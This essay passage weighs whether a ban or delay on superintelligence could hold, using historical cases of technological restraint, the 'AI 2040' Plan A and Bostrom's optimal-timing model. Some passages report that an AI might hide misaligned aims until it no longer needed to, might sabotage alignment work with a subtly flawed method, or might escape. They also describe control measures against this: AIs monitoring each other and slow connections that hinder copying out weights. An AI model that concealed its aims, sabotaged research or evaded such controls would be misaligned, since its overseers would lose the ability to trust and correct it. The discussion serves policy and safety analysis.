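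Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored getting nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. So about two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, but more than half of those that launched a programme succeeded. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear-armed countries.

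International inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium that countries declare. Reactors and enrichment plants are hard to hide, although Iraq concealed a weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan with its nuclear weapons, which gave them a substitute for having their own.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) suggests that civilian nuclear power did not spread the bomb as feared partly because the fear led governments to adopt policies to prevent it. More's verdict is therefore too harsh. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only country that joined it, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb.

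The Non-Proliferation Treaty is now under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). SIPRI also estimates there that the nuclear-armed countries still have 12,187 warheads. By October, Iran was at war with the United States and had to decide whether to stay in the treaty (Inkstick, *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, 2026).

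### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required the United States to give them up. Joy called this "a shining example of relinquishment". By his account, the reason was that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create, but hostile countries and terrorists could then copy them easily. The United States also lost little by the decision, since it had nuclear weapons and many officers doubted that germs would be useful in battle.

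The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

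This history gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers will expose secret AI projects. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Even if it averaged only 10,000 employees over 15 years, that is 150,000 person-years of work with only one major defection. If each employee had had a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, there would have been about 1,500 reports. A closed dictatorship can evidently make that chance far smaller.

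### Cloned and edited babies

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, which produces a baby with the same genes as an existing person. The United States has no federal ban, and no international body inspects clinics. A few infertile couples and publicity-seekers wanted to try it, but IVF and donated eggs or sperm already met most of the demand.

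Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. A company called Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never provided evidence, although a DNA test could have shown whether the claim was true. The technical obstacles have since shrunk. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, though many of the pregnancies failed.

Rules against heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, held for a much shorter time. Researchers adapted CRISPR for gene editing in 2012, and by 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used it on embryos that became twin girls. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already wash a father's sperm to prevent him from passing on the virus.

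Chinese guidelines already forbade implanting edited embryos, but He Jiankui kept his work quiet until a journalist found it in a register of clinical trials. A court sent him to prison for three years. His breach led China to make implanting edited embryos a crime, but by then the children had been born. If someone broke a ban on building superintelligence, it might not be possible to punish them afterwards.

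### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, safe to handle and worth billions of dollars to the makers of refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, DuPont, resisted regulation for years. But in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first limited CFCs and later phased them out.

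Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs. Members couldn't buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont and its competitors lost the CFC market but could sell replacement chemicals.

Scientists can check whether countries are complying by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Production of the banned chemicals is down by about 99%, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

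### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth nearly always uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it, so it might spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants.

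In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for such work. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. They would still allow research on mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell and which might work as long-lasting drugs.

It is too soon to count this as a success. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had the chance to ignore the request. The request also relied on laboratories and funders to police themselves. But the case shows that researchers can turn against their own project before it becomes possible, if a disaster would threaten them along with everyone else.

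### How do researchers choose their cases?

Six cases are a small sample, and scholars have looked for more. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that countries have delayed or abandoned many promising technologies that people at the time considered inevitable. Maas has a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper investigation. The list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that scatter radioactive dust, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb with the force of ten billion tonnes of TNT.

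In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that seem to have advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. One example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has studied a few cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then investigates promising ones. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished investigations, on nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and weapons as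 plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

This method can show that restraint happens, but not how often, because nobody has a list of all the tempting technologies. Resisting 160 technologies would make restraint normal if 200 were tempting, but rare if 20,000 were.

The examples that come to mind are also a biased sample. Failed bans make the news, as when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon, but few people remember the weapons that officials considered and quietly dropped. Most people therefore probably underestimate how common restraint is.

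Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. Secret violations look like compliance until someone exposes them, so the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success in 1978. Some abandoned technologies also didn't work well enough. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out a century ago partly because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries were also much worse then.

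When a technology isn't pursued, it can be hard to tell whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But the benefits would be spread across the world, so no company could collect most of them. AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own examples to be uncertainty about who would profit.

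### How does superintelligence compare?

The table sets superintelligence beside the six cases:

| Technology | Value to those who wanted it | Can outsiders see it? | Substitute | Who would a disaster hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High, military | Usually | Protection by an ally | Mainly the target, unless it retaliates |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful, military | Rarely | Nuclear weapons | The target, and perhaps the user |
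| Human cloning | Low | Only after a birth | IVF | The child |
| Heritable gene editing | Low so far | Only after a birth | Embryo testing | The child and descendants |
| CFCs | High, commercial | Yes, by testing the air | Other chemicals | Everyone, slowly |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Rarely | Mirror molecules | Everyone, including the maker |
| Superintelligence | Very high, commercial and military | Large data centres yes, algorithms no | Tool AI, in part | Everyone, including the maker |

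The high value of superintelligence is the biggest obstacle to restraint. Companies already earn money from weaker AI, and each improvement brings in more. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* noted that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later. A nuclear power station takes much longer to pay off, so political support for strict rules may be harder to win for AI than for nuclear power.

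Tool AI is a poorer substitute for AI agents than other chemicals were for CFCs. Refrigerators cool just as well with the replacements, but many customers prefer agents to tools.

AI needs scarce chips, which makes a ban easier to enforce. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than biological ones, though Joy was right that ideas are easy to copy. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that past restrictions on technology lasted a long time without a global police state, and the same could be true of AI for as long as it depends on those chips.

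The danger to builders could also deter them from making superintelligence. Grace argues that there is no strong economic incentive to build a machine that would probably destroy its maker. But the danger deters only people who believe in it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer, whereas there might be no undeniable evidence that superintelligence is dangerous until it causes a disaster.

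A taboo on AI like the one that held back geoengineering would also come late. Geoengineering was such a small field that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. AI already has a huge body of research, and many people have built careers on it.

AI Impacts also argues that a ban on superintelligence could fail completely because of one violator, since a single superintelligence might endanger everyone. By contrast, two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the risk. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons.

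### Decades, or for good?

People have often delayed technologies for decades. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons still don't have them, and no confirmed human clone has appeared in almost 30 years. These cases refute the claim that somebody will soon build whatever can be built, but not Bostrom's conjecture, which is about the long run.

It is much harder to find a case in which everyone permanently gave up something highly profitable. CFCs come closest, but their makers had substitutes to sell. There was never much money in human cloning, and most countries that have had nuclear weapons have kept them.

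Even a perfect record is weak evidence that a ban will last for ever, because small risks add up, as they do in Dewey's model. If there were a 2% chance each year of someone producing a cloned baby, there would still be about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one. The yearly chance may also rise as the technology becomes easier, which is the process behind Bostrom's conjecture.

People's beliefs about whether dangerous technologies have been given up before can affect whether they are given up again. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians, Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who warn that influential people's belief that technology drives history "has real consequences". Restraint depends on trust between rivals, and a government that knows how often countries have held back from dangerous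 technologies for decades has more reason to try an agreement.

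## Does delay avoid the problem or only postpone it, and at what cost?

Countries have often held back dangerous technologies for decades but rarely permanently. Whether a few decades would be enough depends on what people want the delay to achieve.

Only a permanent ban, like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, could avoid the control problem, and it would have to hold for ever. A temporary ban or a slowdown postpones the problem. A temporary ban lasts until people have met some requirement, such as knowing how to build superintelligence safely. Its supporters assume that the problem is solvable and that people will recognise a solution when they have one. A slowdown lets AI keep improving at a limited pace, on the assumption that safety research can keep up.

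Many supporters of a ban want it to end one day. Scher and colleagues would keep their ban only until AI development can go ahead without the risks. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically enhanced researchers.

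### Who would decide that it was safe?

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't explain who would judge whether there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety, or how.

A vote of experts could mislead. If 90% of them put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other 10% put it at 50%, most people would call that a consensus, but the average estimate is 5.9%. Somebody would also have to choose the experts. Company researchers know the systems best but have the most to gain from a favourable verdict.

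Tests have other weaknesses. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo warned that a clever AI might realise that its aims differed from its makers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. A dangerous AI that hid nothing could also pass by luck. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five independent tests 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a system with a 20% risk and about once in 3,000 attempts for one with an 80% risk. Tests like these can therefore catch a very dangerous system, but passing them doesn't show that a system is nearly safe.

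A workable exit condition would therefore need more than test results. Developers might have to explain why their method should still work on a more capable AI, and then let experts from rival countries try to break it, since rivals would have a strong motive to find faults. Governments would do best to settle the standard before anyone knew whose system had to meet it. Bostrom doubts that they could write sensible criteria precisely enough.

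Officials might also keep finding reasons to wait. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. They are rarely very old or very ill, so each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could probably keep the ban in place after the other thought the problem was solved.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan for using a delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one describes what they think should happen instead, which they call Plan A. They assume that the American government makes good choices while other countries pursue their own interests. The main steps are:

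1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They declare their computing facilities and temporarily stop training new models.
2. They move nearly all AI chips to monitored data centres.
3. In the early 2030s companies resume training under a limit on how capable their models may be. Both countries raise the limit at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and set these to work on alignment.
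5. In about 2040, once they are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. The AIs then develop superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains this pace in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A much longer delay would give cheating countries time to succeed, and would let hardware and algorithms improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI.

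Plan A would forbid companies from setting off an intelligence explosion by automating AI research. It would also require "total research transparency", meaning companies would publish their algorithms and training methods. A company that had to publish its discoveries would gain less by racing to make them. Other countries could spot dangerous work and ask for a ban on it, and the public could see what values a company was giving its AI. Companies would keep customers' conversations private. They would also keep secret the weights of their best models (the numbers a model learns in training), because a terrorist or a secret project could use a stolen copy.

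The delay mainly adds labour for safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in a decade, but he thinks a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. Together they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every year.

Nobody could be sure at first that these AIs were trustworthy, so people would rely on capability control. They would keep the AIs in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies would monitor their work and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence, but he expects it to work on AIs at the level of human experts.

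Plan A therefore needs a direct solution in two stages. People must first get honest work out of huge numbers of expert-level AIs that they do not yet know how to align, and then use that work to align a superintelligence. A disloyal AI could sabotage this work without escaping, by proposing an alignment method with a subtle flaw and waiting for people to adopt it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if countries follow the plan, though they could extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. He and his colleagues put the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%.

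### Is Plan A the right kind of delay?

Some critics consider Plan A too permissive and would stop AI progress completely, an approach AI Futures Project calls Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group expects even a well-run Plan S to collapse within about a decade, restarting the race. The START treaties on nuclear weapons, for instance, lasted about thirty years. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 28% chance of lasting 25 years. The group would prefer Plan S if it expected the deal to be stable and thought more capable AIs would add little to safety research.

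But Plan A could collapse too, and it would leave the world with far more computing power than a full stop would. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, warns that this extra power could fuel a very fast intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks the present race is 99% likely to end in extinction has little to lose from a faster one. But if the present risk is 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would keep progress gradual, the extra chips could raise it considerably.

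Kokotajlo and his colleagues try to prevent this with "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its machines before the other could seize them. But in the scenario only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend" that AI pays for. An American president might hesitate to destroy the machines that supported nearly everyone. In a follow-up post, *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) suggests a version that limits compute more tightly than algorithms, which would answer Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce.

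Another worry is that millions of expert-level AIs would invent superintelligence within a few years, whatever the rules. One reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* was that there have rarely been sudden design advances that work with far less compute than the leading models use. But those advances depended on human researchers, and a billion fast AI researchers might find them more often.

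Others think Plan A is too optimistic about politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington would be most likely to refuse. Kokotajlo answers that Americans have their own reasons to want a deal, because in a race they could lose control of their AIs or their democracy. His answer explains why a wise government would accept the deal, but not how to get such a government.

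*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the problem of exit conditions again. Plan A describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but hardly covers how they would make decisions together. Kokotajlo expects the arrangement to resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. But that alliance had a visible enemy and broke up soon after defeating it, while the United States and China would have to agree on when an invisible danger had passed.

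People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology think Plan A would delay useful products for nothing. Alexander replies that if AI brings only modest improvements in the 2040s, the choice of plan hardly matters. He is partly right, because a limit on capability restricts nobody until AI reaches it, but the inspections and publication rules would still be expensive. In the Plan A scenario, the economy almost doubles each year even during the slowdown. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi finds the scenario's economic forecasts too optimistic, but thinks the plan would still work if the effects were much smaller.

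### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if humanity eventually obtains every important capability, as his technological completion conjecture predicts, the order in which it obtains them may determine whether it survives, just as a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the virus.

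Delaying superintelligence is worthwhile only if people use the time to make it safer. Suppose that engineered germs carry a 5% risk of extinction unless a safe superintelligence arrives in time to prevent it, and that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of its own. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If the germs come first, humanity faces both dangers and the total is 14.5%. But if people use the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 4%, the total falls to 8.8%.

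In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wanted people to speed up the development of technologies that favour defenders, such as air filters that stop infections, more secure software and better ways to check information. He preferred defences that many people could use without a central authority. His proposal overlaps with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

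One objection is that imperfect defences only delay disaster. If they cut the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending attack from 4% to 1%, the chance of surviving 20 years rises from 44% to 82%, but the chance of surviving a century is still only 37%. Something else has to end the danger, as in Dewey's model of repeated risk.

The objection is stronger when the threat is a superintelligence than when it is people misusing weaker AI. Software patches and air filters block particular kinds of attack, and a superintelligence would look for one that nobody had thought of. Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough if superintelligence came soon. In 2025 he suggested a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

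Safety research can also increase the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) points out that selfish developers should accept more risk than is good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always help. For example, a company willing to take a 20% risk would hold back a system with a 30% risk. If a new technique cut that risk to 20%, the company would launch, and humanity would be in more danger than without the technique.

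### The case against delay

If chips and algorithms keep improving while developers can't train new models, the delay creates an overhang of unused capacity, and its end could bring a sudden jump in capability. If available hardware grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved 1.5-fold, developers could train a model with about 740 times as much effective compute after a five-year pause as before it. People would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.

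The size of the jump depends on what a delay restricts. If factories also stopped making AI chips, better algorithms would produce a roughly eightfold jump. Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they doubled it every three months, developers would need nearly two and a half years to use up the 740-fold gain. A gradual increase works only if the delay ends as planned, so a collapse of the agreement is the bigger worry.

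Like Kurzweil, Bostrom worries that restrictions could drive research underground, and he adds that AI work might move to less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, it might also move into the armed forces, with less public oversight. In each case, the people most willing to obey the rules would fall behind.

This is a serious objection to a voluntary or single-country pause. Inspections across all the leading countries would restrict careless developers too, although they could miss small secret projects. Bostrom is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But any lead currently lasts only a few months.

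Delaying superintelligence would also delay any benefits it might bring. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, which a superintelligence might learn to prevent. A ban could keep some of the benefits by permitting narrow AI for medicine, as the draft treaty does. Alexander argues that even the slower progress in Plan A could produce a cure for cancer by 2035. But if only a superintelligence could stop people from ageing, many people would die during a long delay who could otherwise have been saved.

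**Concentrated power.** Bostrom fears that a global enforcement system could become totalitarian. Supporters of a ban reply that an uncontrolled race could also leave a few people in control of the most powerful AI. But the danger from enforcement grows the longer a ban lasts, because inspections would have to become more intrusive if dangerous AI came to need less hardware.

Bostrom adds that a pause might come too early. If nothing bad happened, people might decide that the warnings were wrong and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

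### How long should people wait?

In his paper, Bostrom treats the choice of whether to delay as a calculation. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, who might wait for a better surgeon but could die in the meantime. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play that game stay alive.

He counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once, while a successful one would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of another 1,400 years.

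If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 years was more than 40 years, so a risk of up to 97% would be acceptable. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be up to 33%.

People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time, in years, is

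*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the present yearly death rate (1/40, or 2.5%), and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). When the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately.

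Suppose that the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Then *r* is 0.105, and people should wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk will be about 19%. Waiting longer would reduce the risk by another two percentage points a year. But 2.5% of people would die each year, and most of them would have benefited from a launch, so the gain would no longer outweigh the loss. Life expectancy is 700 years if people launch at once and about 910 if they wait 9.4 years.

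The best wait changes greatly with the rate of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is 20% now | Wait if it is 50% now | Wait if it is 80% now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

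Long waits make sense mainly when safety improves at a moderate rate, or when the initial risk is very high. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough. If it improves very slowly, most people alive today would die before the wait had done much good.

In Bostrom's main example, the wait rises from 9.4 years to about 11.3 if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. Giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the wait, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

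He also expects safety research to speed up once a nearly finished system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He predicts very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a long slowdown. He therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He doesn't offer this as a policy, because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

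That advice works only if developers can stop at the last moment, when competition is fiercest. It also assumes that a nearly finished system is safe to study, but an AI capable enough to reveal the real problems might also be able to escape.

The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is also too high for the near future. At 170,000 deaths a day, less than 0.8% of people die each year. The average person can expect to live about 40 more years, but most of the risk of dying comes near the end of that time. If I put the current rate into the same formula, the wait in the main example rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population would age during the wait.

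Bostrom says that the risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. Read that way, his simplest model would justify killing 96% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and almost nobody would accept that. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

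### Counting future generations

In this paper, Bostrom doesn't count people who don't yet exist. He did count them in a 2003 article on delaying technology, and reached a very different conclusion. If humanity survives, it could last for billions of years and settle other galaxies, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

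Waiting is still dangerous on this view, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder's model compares that continuing danger with the risk of launching superintelligence, and he was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The table compares the two views when the risk of launching today is 50%. The figures for future generations are based on the wait that gives humanity the best chance of long-term survival, except in the last row, which uses Bostrom's exchange rate of 10 million years for each percentage point.

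| Whose interests count | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, on Bostrom's assumptions | No wait | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| People alive today, at the current death rate | 23 years | 20 years | 2.2 years |
| Future generations, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 170 years | 38 years | 3 years |
| Future generations, with no other risk of extinction | 1,500 years | 170 years | 9 years |

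People who disagree about ethics can nearly agree about timing if safety improves very quickly, but if it improves slowly, one side may want to launch today and the other to wait for centuries. The risk of extinction from other causes also matters. If it were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the wait for future generations in the middle column would fall from 38 years to 17.

Few people hold a pure form of either view. A reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the approach of counting only present people as one part of a fuller ethics, and accepts that parents care about their children's lives. Concern for children favours a longer wait, although concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one.

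Nobody has measured how fast the risk is falling, but governments could make it fall faster by funding safety research during a delay. If they did nothing with the time, launching would be as risky at the end of the delay as at the beginning, and everyone who died while waiting would have lost their chance of a longer life for no gain in safety.
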